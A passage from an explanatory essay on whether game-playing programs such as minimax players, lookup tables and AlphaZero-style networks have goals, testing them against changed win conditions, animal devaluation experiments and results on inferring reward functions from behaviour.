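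Some changes to the win condition don't show whether the builds have different goals. If only diagonals counted, all five moves in the example position would be worth 0, because X's own diagonal is already blocked and X will always have time to block O's. A rule-reading program that tries the squares in order would play 3, as it did before. All three builds would still choose the same move, so someone using this variant as a test might wrongly conclude that they had the same goal.

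### Programs that get the rules when the game starts

Researchers have built programs that read the rules of a game, for reasons that bear on the question of goals. Pell (1992) argued in *METAGAME* that a program's wins at a particular game revealed little about the program, because human researchers had done most of the analysis beforehand. He asks the reader to imagine a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unknown game, have a fixed time to write a program for it, and be paid by the number of games the program wins. The most specialised advice that experts on computer games could offer would be a list of champion programs, starting with Deep Thought, a leading chess computer of the time, if the game is chess. The list would be almost useless for a game that wasn't on it.

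Pell proposed a contest in which one program generates new games and the competing programs receive the rules as input. Humans can no longer help with the analysis once the contest starts. He wanted the class of games to be diverse enough that nobody could analyse every game in advance and build the results into a program.

This requirement also closes a gap in Shah's test. Anyone who knew the reversed rule was coming could print a table for each version of tic-tac-toe and add a line of code to choose between them. This program would pass the test without any search, but it would fail if the rules changed in a way its maker had not prepared for. Success under a new win condition is therefore better evidence of a goal if the builder could not have foreseen the condition.

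In *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0*, Pell lists chess, checkers, "lose_chess" and "lose_checkers" among the games supplied with his software. In the usual losing versions of these games, players win by getting rid of their own pieces. A program that takes rules as input has to play both chess and losing chess with the same code, even though giving away a queen usually hurts a player in chess and helps in losing chess. Pell also wrote Metagamer, a program that analyses the rules of a new game and builds an evaluation function from them. A new win condition can therefore change how Metagamer values unfinished positions as well as finished ones.

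Since 2005, researchers have also held an international competition in general game playing. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe its aim as building systems that learn to play many kinds of games skilfully when given only the rules. A central server sends each program its role, a description of the game in a formal logical language, and the time limits, which in one sample match are 90 seconds to prepare and 30 seconds for each move. The server does not send the game's name, so a program can't look up "tic-tac-toe" in a library of prepared strategies.

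The description includes a score from 0 to 100 for each player at each ending. In tic-tac-toe, the player using X gets 100 for a line of Xs, 50 for a full board with no line, and 0 for a line of Os. Two more statements in the description award 100 and 0 to the player using O. To reverse the game, an experimenter exchanges X and O in the four statements that award 100 or 0 and leaves the statements about legal moves the same. The language defines moves and scores separately, so either can be changed alone, as the table of three builds requires.

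A clerical error in these scores would have the same effect as the swapped +1 and −1 discussed earlier. Such a program therefore pursues winning only to the extent that its rules describe winning correctly.

More recently, Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposed a similar test with rules in ordinary English, a format that large language models have made practical. The magazine calls it the Gardner test, after its contributor Martin Gardner, who wrote about reversed tic-tac-toe almost 70 years ago. A program would learn the rules only when the game began and would fail if it did not follow them exactly.

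Such a test would be more useful for studying goals if it recorded legal play and pursuit of the new goal separately, because a single pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between two kinds of error. A program that puts an X on an occupied square has misapplied the rules about moves, while one that makes only legal moves but quickly completes a row in the reversed game may be pursuing the wrong goal.

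### AlphaZero and nine new kinds of chess

Most strong game-playing programs do not read the rules in this way. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the result on a scale from −1 to +1. A search then explores what might follow from these moves and refines the estimate. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the training process scores each finished game by the rules as −1, 0 or +1 and adjusts the network to predict that score. The researchers trained a separate copy for each game.

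Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used the same method to study chess under different rules. They made nine changes, one at a time, and trained AlphaZero from scratch for each. Eight changed which moves were legal, for example by banning castling, letting players capture their own pieces, or letting pawns move sideways. The ninth changed only the result of stalemate, which occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Stalemate is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this version it was a win for the player who forced it.

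The newly trained programs used the new moves heavily. When pawns could move sideways, they did so in 99.6% of games, and these sideways moves accounted for 11.4% of all moves. The other pieces lost value relative to the more mobile pawns. Tomašev and colleagues estimated piece values from 10,000 fast games and found that a knight was worth about 3 pawns in ordinary chess but only 1.8 in this version.

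Changing the result of a stalemate affected the opening much less than letting pawns move sideways did. The researchers measured how badly each new network's preferences predicted ordinary opening play over the first ten moves by each side, with 0 meaning identical preferences. The difference was 24.23 for sideways pawns but only 2.59 for the stalemate rule. Some of the 2.59 may come from training the two networks separately. Someone who watched only the openings could easily conclude that the two programs were playing for the same result.

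When stalemate counted as a win, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate. The researchers say this figure overstates how much the rule mattered, because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could have given checkmate. But those choices make the figure better evidence about the program's goal. Shannon and Stanford both named checkmate as the goal of chess, and a program aiming specifically at checkmate would have delivered it whenever it could. AlphaZero treated the two endings as interchangeable, as one would expect if its target was a score of +1.

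When the rules changed, though, the researchers discarded AlphaZero's old network and trained a new one under the new rules from the start. So, unlike Shah's minimax player, no trained AlphaZero program had to adapt to a change. The name "AlphaZero" covers both a training method and the programs it produces, and it was the method that worked for ten versions of chess. To find out whether a trained program would still try to win after someone redefined winning, researchers would have to keep the network and change the rules.

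### New rules with an old evaluation

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, ran this experiment on programs similar to AlphaZero. They trained each network on one game for 20 hours, then used it unchanged to guide search in another game. Its opponent was a network trained for the same time on the second game. Each pair played 300 games.

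One of the games was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Five networks had trained on ordinary Hex, on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. They then played misère Hex, in which the player who connects their sides loses, on an 11×11 board and won none of their games. The network trained on misère Hex lost every game of ordinary Hex on all five boards.

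A version of the example position shows how a search can have the right rules and still choose badly. Suppose a program scores finished games by the reversed rule but keeps the ordinary minimax values for unfinished positions, and looks one move ahead. Square 3 ends the game in a loss, so the program correctly scores it as −1. The other four moves leave the game unfinished, so it uses the old values, which are 0 for square 6 and −1 for 7, 8 and 9. It therefore plays 6, which loses by force under the reversed rule, while 7, 8 and 9 would have drawn.

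So this program behaves like neither of the two search programs in the earlier table. Looking two moves ahead doesn't help, because 6 and 7 then tie at 0 and the program tries 6 first. Looking three moves ahead, it gives 6 a value of −1 and plays 7, but this is partly luck. The old values count against 6 because O could complete a diagonal, which O would now avoid. Only a search that reaches the end of every game can do without the old values altogether.

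Something similar probably happened in Hex. The programs ran 800 search iterations per move on a board of 121 cells, so early in a game the search would seldom have reached a finished position where the new rule applied. In unfinished positions, it had to rely on a network that had learned to rate a nearly complete chain as nearly a win.

This explanation fits the result, but the result does not prove it. A network may lose every game because it is competently pursuing the old goal, or because it is bad at the new game. Soemers and colleagues found similar failures where the goal had not changed. In Breakthrough, a race to get a piece to the far side of the board, networks trained on square boards won at most 2.67% of their games on hexagonal ones. The network trained on 19×19 Hex lost every game on the smaller boards. Win rates alone therefore can't show that the networks lost the misère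 games because they were pursuing the old goal. The way they lost would be better evidence. Misère Hex has no draws, so the loser always completes a chain. A network still playing for a chain should complete one early, while a network that is bad at the new game should do so only when it is running out of alternatives.

The zero is more striking beside the results for other board sizes. The network trained on 9×9 Hex won every game against the networks trained on 13×13 and 19×19 boards, playing on those larger boards. Scientific American's claim that AlphaZero would be "completely flummoxed" by a game it had not learned is therefore too strong for changes in board size, at least when the network design accepts boards of any size, as this one does. The larger boards slowed training, so those opponents had learned less in their 20 hours. Even so, what the 9×9 network had learned about connecting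 two sides helped it on bigger boards, but was useless or harmful once connecting meant losing.

After another 20 hours of training on misère Hex, the network from the ordinary 11×11 game won 98.33% of its games against the one trained only on misère Hex. It had trained for twice as long, but half of that time was on the opposite objective. When the researchers reset the network's final layers before retraining, it still won 93%. Much of what it had learned was apparently about how chains form, which is useful whether the aim is to make a chain or avoid making one. The 19×19 network still won only 3.33% of its games after retraining, so an extra 20 hours of training does not guarantee that a network will adapt.

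A program of this kind falls between the rule-reading program and the fixed-target program. Its search uses the new rules, but its evaluation still reflects the old ones. Which of the two controls a move depends on how far ahead the program can search.

### Two defences of the lookup table

The table did badly on both changes, but some people would still say that a goal is involved. The commenter on Shah's essay places the goal in the process that made the table. Crediting the maker with a goal is reasonable, but it differs from crediting the table with one, as a change of rules shows. Suppose the maker is a program that reads the rules, prints a table and shuts down. If someone reverses the win condition the next day, we can use the maker's goal to predict which table it would print if run again, but the existing table still plays 3. If the maker instead keeps running and prints a new table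 whenever the rules change, the maker and the table together respond to a new definition of winning. We could fairly say that this larger system plays to win and only stores its answers in the table.

The same distinction applies to AlphaZero. Its training method can produce a player for each set of rules, much as the maker can produce a table. A trained and deployed network cannot do this by itself, and the misère Hex results give some idea of how badly it may play under new rules without retraining.

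The other defence starts from the table's success. A good description of a system should be short and predict what the system does. "It plays to win" is short, and it correctly predicts that the table will complete a row when it can and block one when it must. A list of the table's moves would predict more but would be much longer. On this view, "it plays to win" is the best description of any table that plays well enough, even one with a few mistakes in it, whether or not the table contains a search.

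This is a good argument about ordinary tic-tac-toe, and someone who will only see the table play that game loses little by thinking of it as a player that wants to win. That description is shorter than the table, but by less than it seems, since Lomont's unbeatable table has only 22 entries. A more serious problem is that "it plays to get three in a row and to stop its opponent doing so" is also short and, under the ordinary rules, predicts exactly as much. Good play in the ordinary game therefore can't make winning the *best* description.

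Once the rules change, neither description fits the table in every case. "It plays to win" wrongly predicts 7, 8 or 9 when three in a row loses. "It plays for three in a row" gets that case right, but wrongly predicts 6 when square 3 is closed. The description that fits every case is "it plays whatever would have been a good move under the old rules." This description is also short, and it refers to winning only to explain why somebody once chose the moves.

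## How do psychologists test an animal for a goal, and would the program pass?

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be no different from the lookup table. It may press to get the food, or it may just press whenever it sees the lever, because food has followed pressing before. Drummond and Niv (2024) present these as competing theories of learning. According to the psychologist Edward Tolman, the rat has learned that pressing produces food. According to Edward Thorndike, it has only learned to respond to the lever, and the food strengthened that response without becoming part of what the rat knows. Both theories predict that the rat will press, but only Tolman's predicts that it will press less once it stops wanting the food or once pressing stops producing it. Psychologists have a standard experiment for each of these two cases.

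### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation makes the food less attractive and leaves everything else alone. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters create such an aversion by making the animal ill after it eats. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls, whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

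The control group rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation, because every rat had acquired an aversion and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No rat had pressed the lever and received food it disliked, so to press less, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting.

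Experimenters therefore withhold the food during the test, which psychologists call testing in extinction. If pressing delivered the spoiled food, the food would punish each press, and even a rat that didn't know what the lever was for would gradually stop. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing at the normal rate while no food came, even though they disliked the food and visited the food tray less often. Once presses delivered the food again, one group of these rats pressed less. An experimenter who saw only this later stage would have wrongly concluded that they had been pressing for the food all along.

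A revaluation test changes the value of an outcome and checks whether an animal or program changes its behaviour before any new training. The misère Hex matches that Soemers and colleagues ran with unchanged networks meet this condition. The matches after another 20 hours of training do not, because by then the networks had learned from the new results.

### Making the lever pointless

Contingency degradation breaks the connection between the lever and the food but leaves the food as attractive as before. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, one group of mice continued to earn pellets by pressing, while another received pellets at random times whether or not they pressed. After seven days, the researchers tested both groups without pellets. A mouse that presses because it expects pressing to produce food should press less after receiving the random pellets,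 since it could get them without pressing. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe a harsher version in which responding prevents the reward.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) summarises them as a belief criterion and a desire criterion, which require evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome and that it wants the outcome. Contingency degradation tests the belief and devaluation tests the desire, but an animal can pass the devaluation test only if it also knows what its behaviour produces.

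The criteria exclude some behaviour that looks purposeful. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal because food had always followed it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died out. Once it did, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, it would have had little reason to start again after getting food without pecking.

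Heyes and Dickinson add that evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so even behaviour that involves no beliefs or desires will look rational in ordinary situations. An experimenter therefore has to create situations in which the usual connections no longer hold, and would have to test the lookup table in the same way.

Hommel thinks that even these criteria may assume too much. Observers find it efficient to describe behaviour by a goal, and may then suppose that something inside the animal corresponds to that goal. He cites Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which have only a few simple parts but respond to light as if they had preferences. This is a good objection to inferring goals from how purposeful a movement looks, but it is weaker against the devaluation test, because a vehicle wired to approach a light would keep approaching it whatever had happened there before.

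### When an action becomes a habit

Rats do not always pass this test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic finding that rats press less for devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit, which the surroundings trigger automatically. The test therefore shows whether an action is goal-directed at a particular stage of training, not whether the animal has goals. In the amphetamine experiment, the rats pressed the lever out of habit but, in the same session, went to the food tray according to what the food was worth to them.

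The relation between practice and habit is more complicated than the classic finding suggests. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, as expected, but also insensitive after only two or eight. A rat that is insensitive after so few sessions may not yet have learned what the lever does, in which case calling its pressing a "habit" would be misleading.

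The effect of long training has been hard to find in humans, though de Wit and colleagues tried five times. In one experiment, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, after either two or 33 practice trials with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist's, and the extra practice made no significant difference.

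Two of the five attempts repeated the only earlier study that had found the effect. In that study, people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the New York replication, participants who trained for three days pressed an average of 8,642 times, compared with 1,897 for those who trained for one. Both groups still pressed less for the snack they were tired of. The Amsterdam replication didn't find a training effect either.

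Later, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported inducing habits with a game-like phone app that people used in daily life, although the most engaged users tended to stay goal-directed despite getting more training. The failures to induce habits are a bigger problem for the claim that repetition turns human actions into habits than for devaluation as a test of goals, since participants in all these experiments could have ignored the change in the outcome's value but mostly did not.

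Failing the test is harder to interpret. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or may just be bad at acting on goals, and the test alone cannot show which.

### Tree search and stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), proposed a model of the two kinds of action that brings the rat very close to a game-playing program. They suggest that the brain has one system that searches a tree of possible consequences and another that stores a single number for each action. Both try to estimate the same quantity, Q(s,a), which is the chance of eventually getting a reward after taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as possible from then on:

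```
Q(s,a) = R(s)                        if the task is over at s
Q(s,a) = sum over next situations s' of
         T(s,a,s') × max over a' of Q(s',a')   otherwise
```

Here T(s,a,s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and R(s) is the probability of reward at an ending. Apart from the probabilities, this is the minimax recursion without an opponent.

In the simplest version of the task, the rat has to press the lever and then go to the food tray. Eating the food is worth 1 and every other ending is worth 0, so pressing is worth 1. Suppose the food becomes worthless. The tree-search system works through the steps again, finds a 0 at the end, and now values pressing at 0. The other system has the number 1 stored for pressing and no record of where it came from. Eating the food elsewhere can teach it that the food is now bad, but the number for pressing changes only after the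 rat presses and experiences what follows.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain at the time. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early in training, but each step of a search adds error. Stored values need more experience to become accurate but involve no further calculation, so they should take over after long training. The model also accounts for two exceptions. Rats trained extensively with two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation, because their experience is divided between the two actions. Going to the food tray also tends to remain sensitive, because it is only one step from the food, though Daw and colleagues admit the evidence for this is weaker.

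The model reproduces the broad pattern in simulations of simplified tasks, which is all its makers aimed for. It doesn't easily explain the rats that failed after two sessions, because tree search is always the more certain system at the start of the simulations. In an exploratory analysis from the phone-app study, people who learned more in the stored-value way were also more likely to be goal-directed, the opposite of what the model would suggest.

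Whether or not rats work this way, the model shows that two systems can choose the same action and differ only in whether they take its outcome into account. Daw and colleagues say that both are pursuing "identical rational ends". Heyes and Dickinson would not use "pursuing" so loosely, because the stored-value system does not represent the food and so can't be said to want anything.

### Giving the programs the same tests

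To copy Adams and Dickinson's experiment, we need a position where a program can win in two ways, so that we can spoil one and leave the other. We can use the earlier example of a delayed win, where X is to move.

```
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 4 | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

Taking square 9 would win at once on the diagonal, but the rule-reading program takes square 4, which wins a turn later through the middle row or the left column.

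Suppose the rules now count a row or column of Xs as a draw, but a diagonal still wins. After 4, O can block the diagonal by playing 9, so 4 is worth only 0, and the program switches to 9. If the rules count diagonals as a draw instead, 4 is still worth +1 and the program keeps playing it, like the control rats that had an aversion to the free food. The rule-reading program therefore passes the devaluation test. The fixed-target program and a lookup table copied from it play 4 in both cases because they don't receive the new scores.

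Contingency degradation is harder to turn into a test for a program. In the main example, X has 1 and 2 and can win on 3. Suppose that after X's next move, an umpire puts an X on square 3 if there isn't one there already. X now gets the row wherever it plays, so all five moves are worth +1. A minimax program that tries 3 first will still play 3, and would seem to have failed. But an animal stops pressing a useless lever partly because pressing takes effort, and a program's moves take none, so it has no reason to stop playing 3.

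The harsher version works better. In it, the umpire completes the row after any move except 3. If X plays 3, the umpire erases the mark, so X wastes the turn and O can win on 6. The other four moves win. If both search programs get the effects of moves from the rules, both will play 6, while the table still lists 3. So the fixed-target program meets the belief criterion but fails the desire criterion when the experimenter changes the value through the rules.

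A network trained by reward will fail both tests if it picks moves without searching and has no input for the rules. Kool (2018) groups lookup tables of stored values with function approximators, which include neural networks, as alternatives to planning that need less computation. Like the stored-value system in a rat, such a network has learned from past results but kept no separate record of what made them good. It will keep playing as before until someone trains it on the new results.

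Even a minimax program can form something like a habit. Many game programs save the values of positions they have already searched to avoid calculating them twice. Suppose the rule-reading program did this for every position, including finished ones, and nobody cleared the saved values when the rules changed. In reversed tic-tac-toe, it would look up the old +1 for square 3 and play there. The more games it had played before the change, the more often this would happen, although its code would still contain a search and a utility function.

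### Where the comparison breaks down

An experimenter cannot reach into a rat and change what food is worth to it. The rat has to eat the food, feel ill, and learn from that. A programmer can open the fixed-target program and replace +1 with −1. (Giving new rules to the rule-reading program falls somewhere between the two, and resembles an experiment by de Wit and colleagues in which they told people that some of the coins they had been earning would now cost them points.)

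This matters most for the fixed-target program, which keeps playing 3 after the rule is reversed but stops once a programmer swaps the two numbers in its utility function. The lookup table has no utilities to swap. By this test, the fixed-target program's moves do depend on the value of the outcome, and the objective in its code controls what it does, but the program cannot detect that reversing the rule has changed that value.

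Animals can give false negatives for a similar reason. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that had learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. Making them thirsty instead changed how hard they worked only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could have concluded from their unchanged effort that the rats had no desire for the solution, when thirst had not yet changed how much they valued it.

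The usual explanation is that rats have to learn from experience what a food or drink is worth in a new state. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food or drink makes the tree-search system more certain, so that this system takes control from the stored values. They predict that rats with a damaged stored-value system would not need to taste it first. On either account, an animal can fail the test because of how the experimenter tried to change the value, whereas with a program one can check the value by reading the number.

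But the rat changes its behaviour after discovering for itself that the food has become bad for it, and the programmer's edit skips that discovery. Neither search program could discover that winning had become bad for it, because the rule-reading program uses whatever scores the rules contain and the fixed-target program keeps the ones it has. Passing the test after an edit is good evidence that a program chooses its moves for their outcomes, but no evidence that it can work out for itself how good or bad those outcomes are.

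A trained network may have no value for winning that the programmer can edit. The reward function is part of the training process, so changing it afterward leaves the finished network unchanged. A researcher would have to find where the network represents the value of winning, if it does so anywhere, or supply the new value through an input the network had already learned to use.

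## How many goals fit the same moves?

Someone who can't read or edit a program's code has to infer its goal from its moves, and some goal will fit whatever the moves are. Shah proves this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. The proof starts with any policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do after every possible history, and defines a utility that gives 1 point each time the agent does what the policy would do after that history, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy maximises this utility because it gets the point at every step.

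The construction needs a correction for games because they can end early. In the example position, the lookup table plays square 3, which earns 1 point under this utility and ends the game. Playing 6 instead earns nothing, but if O then blocks, X gets two more moves and can earn a point for each by returning to the table's choices. X can then score 2 points instead of 1, so the table no longer maximises the utility we built for it. We can fix this by giving 1 to every complete game that the table could produce and 0 to every other game.

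With this change, the construction works for a table that plays well, one that plays badly, and one filled in at random. Saying that a program maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour.

Shah was criticising an argument based on coherence theorems. These theorems show that if an agent's choices break certain rules of consistency, some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Some people conclude that a very intelligent agent would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals. But maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals, because even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. Shah adds that most of the assumptions in the best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, concern lotteries. When the result of every action is certain, the theorem requires little more than that preferences aren't circular.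 Tic-tac-toe has no lotteries, which is one reason ordinary play reveals so little about a program's utilities.

### Should only simple goals count?

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every behaviour maximises something, but proposes that a system is goal-directed only if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. "Efficient" could mean that the prediction is quick, which is close to Dennett's original reason for taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer, or that the program making the prediction is short. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly, while one that models the whole world and finds the twitch with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate.

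This standard explains what is wrong with Shah's artificial utilities. The utility we built from the lookup table contains the table, so nobody can use it to predict a move without first looking it up. With the description "it plays to win", we can predict moves in positions nobody has recorded.

However, this standard can count a lookup table as goal-directed even though the table searches for nothing. Shannon's chess dictionary would be enormous, while a program that finds equally good moves by searching to the end of the game needs only the rules and a few lines of code. The shortest program that reproduces the dictionary's moves is therefore probably a search for a win, so the dictionary would count as goal-directed.

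Shah replied that the proposal would also cover laptops. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptop pursues some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version based on speed, because the quickest way to predict a system depends on what the observer knows. The version based on length avoids this objection, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing languages alters every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for chess. In tic-tac-toe, though, the table is short, so that amount could decide whether the table or the search is shorter.

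### The program that minimises

Even a perfect measure of simplicity may not be enough to identify a goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows everything a person would do (the person's policy, π) and wants to find the person's goal. It describes the person by a reward function R, which defines what is good, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits π if p(R) = π.

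If the planner can be irrational in any way at all, every reward function fits, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. Choosing the shortest pair that fits might seem to solve this, but Armstrong and Mindermann give three short pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- The planner always follows π, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- The planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. This is close to Shah's construction.
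- The planner takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these three pairs needs only a few lines beyond a description of π. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so no pair can be much shorter than these.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it has to record which choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this error and the reason it seems larger for chocolate than for wine.

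This last step is weaker than the rest. A sensible account may be long, but so is any description of what a person does, and the sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate that description. A similar argument would show that physicists can't find the laws of nature by looking for simple ones, because one can always write a "law" that lists what happens.

For a minimax program, we can check whether the simplest pair is the sensible one, which consists of minimax and the coded utility. To write any of the three strange pairs for a game as large as chess, we would need a short description of the program's moves, and the shortest one we have is the program itself. Each strange pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a line or two, so choosing the simplest pair would give the correct answer, but only by a small margin.

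It can't choose between (p, R) and (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. We can make this second pair from the tic-tac-toe program by swapping +1 with −1, and "largest" with "smallest":

```
utility(s):
    if X has three in a row: return -1
    if O has three in a row: return +1
    return 0

value(s):
    if s is over:     return utility(s)
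    if X is to move:  return the smallest value(s+a) over legal moves a
    if O is to move:  return the largest value(s+a) over legal moves a

choose(s):
    return the legal move a with the smallest value(s+a)
```

In the example position, this program gives −1 to square 3, 0 to square 6, and +1 to squares 7, 8 and 9. It plays square 3 because that square has the lowest value. It makes the same move as the original program in every position, and its code is just as long.

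This program is trying to win, even though its utility function gives the highest number to a loss. As before, the goal depends on the search that controls the moves, and this search looks for low numbers. Both programs therefore play for three Xs in a row, whichever sign their utility functions give to a win.

The sign would matter if somebody copied the utility function into another program that maximises, because that program would play to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about this use, since they have in mind an AI system that infers what a person wants and then acts on it. They cite a theorem that, whatever such a system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Nobody can rule out that reward function without assuming something about how the person plans.

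More observation can't separate the two tic-tac-toe programs, because they make the same moves under any rules and against any opponent. This is harmless, since they also give identical predictions. The same difficulty is more serious when a program plays badly. For example, the program that scored finished games by the reversed rule but kept the old values for unfinished ones played a losing move when it could have drawn. An observer who assumed that it planned well would conclude that its goal didn't rank a draw above a loss, while one who assumed that its goal did would conclude that it planned badly. Its code shows that the second conclusion is right.

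Armstrong and Mindermann say that an observer without such knowledge needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly make these assumptions about each other, and often agree on them. The paper's formal results also assume that the programming language is "reasonable", a term with no accepted definition. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could have the shortest description of all.

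### What an experimenter can learn

The observer has a much better chance of identifying the agent's goal if it can assume that the agent always acts optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) makes this assumption and lets the observer watch the same agent in several environments. An environment consists of d states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward by γ for each step it has to wait. The observer has to work out the reward function R, which gives a number to each state.

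They divide the observer's difficulties into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability concerns reward functions that no experiment could tell apart. If R is the agent's reward, then αR + c produces the same behaviour in every environment, for any positive α and any constant c. The total discounted reward shows why:

```
sum over t of γ^t × (α R(s_t) + c)
    = α × (sum over t of γ^t × R(s_t)) + c/(1 − γ)
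```

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, and multiplying by α leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Scoring a tic-tac-toe game as +1, 0 and −1 is equivalent to scoring it as 1, 1/2 and 0, with α = 1/2 and c = 1/2.

The formula assumes that the process never ends. If a program received c on every turn of a game that could end, a positive c would make it prolong the game, as Shah's points did. A minimax program receives its utility only once, at the end, so adding a constant doesn't change which moves it chooses.

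An agent that receives the same reward in every state has no reason to prefer one action over another, so any behaviour is optimal for it. No experiment can rule out such a reward, and Amin and Singh do not require the observer to do so.

Experimental unidentifiability, in contrast, means that two rewards would produce different behaviour, but not in the environments the observer has seen. In one of the paper's examples, an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square marked x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through it when this doesn't make the path longer. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, then y has a reward too, and the distances help to show how large it is.

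If the experimenter can create any environment, a simple procedure recovers R to within any chosen error ε, once the rewards have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. Offer the agent direct choices between pairs of states. One experiment can test up to d/2 pairs at once and eliminate half of the candidates, so about log2(d) experiments find the best state. The same method finds the worst.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads either to the best state or to the worst. Adjust the odds after each answer. All the states can go through this step together, and each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty about every one of them.

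The number of experiments therefore grows only as O(log(d/ε)). Tic-tac-toe has 958 possible final positions, and a utility function could in principle give each a different value. About thirty such experiments would be enough to recover all 958 values to within 0.001.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. The experimenter also has to see what the agent would do in every state, not only in those it visits. Amin and Singh regard complete freedom to design environments as unrealistic, and they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10×10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best single-maze method misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average, although a useful method would need to distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 10.

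*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments are enough to identify the reward. In one environment, an observer can assign any value to each state and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour, which leaves one free number per state. With two environments, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from the environments' transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

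Unlike a minimax program, the agents in this result also value variety, so they take better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. How often they choose each action shows how much better they rate it than the others. A minimax program's choices don't show this, because it always chooses the move with the highest score, however small the lead.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts will reveal how the reward depends on a variable that changes independently of the agent, such as the weather. For example, if a tic-tac-toe program's utility included 5 extra points for any game played on a Tuesday, it would still make the same moves every day. Amin and Singh's experimenter could find the extra points, but only by creating an environment in which a move could change the day.

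### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

In these experiments, both the observer and the agent know how the environment works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who knows the agent's utility but not its model of the world. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it, and examines which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

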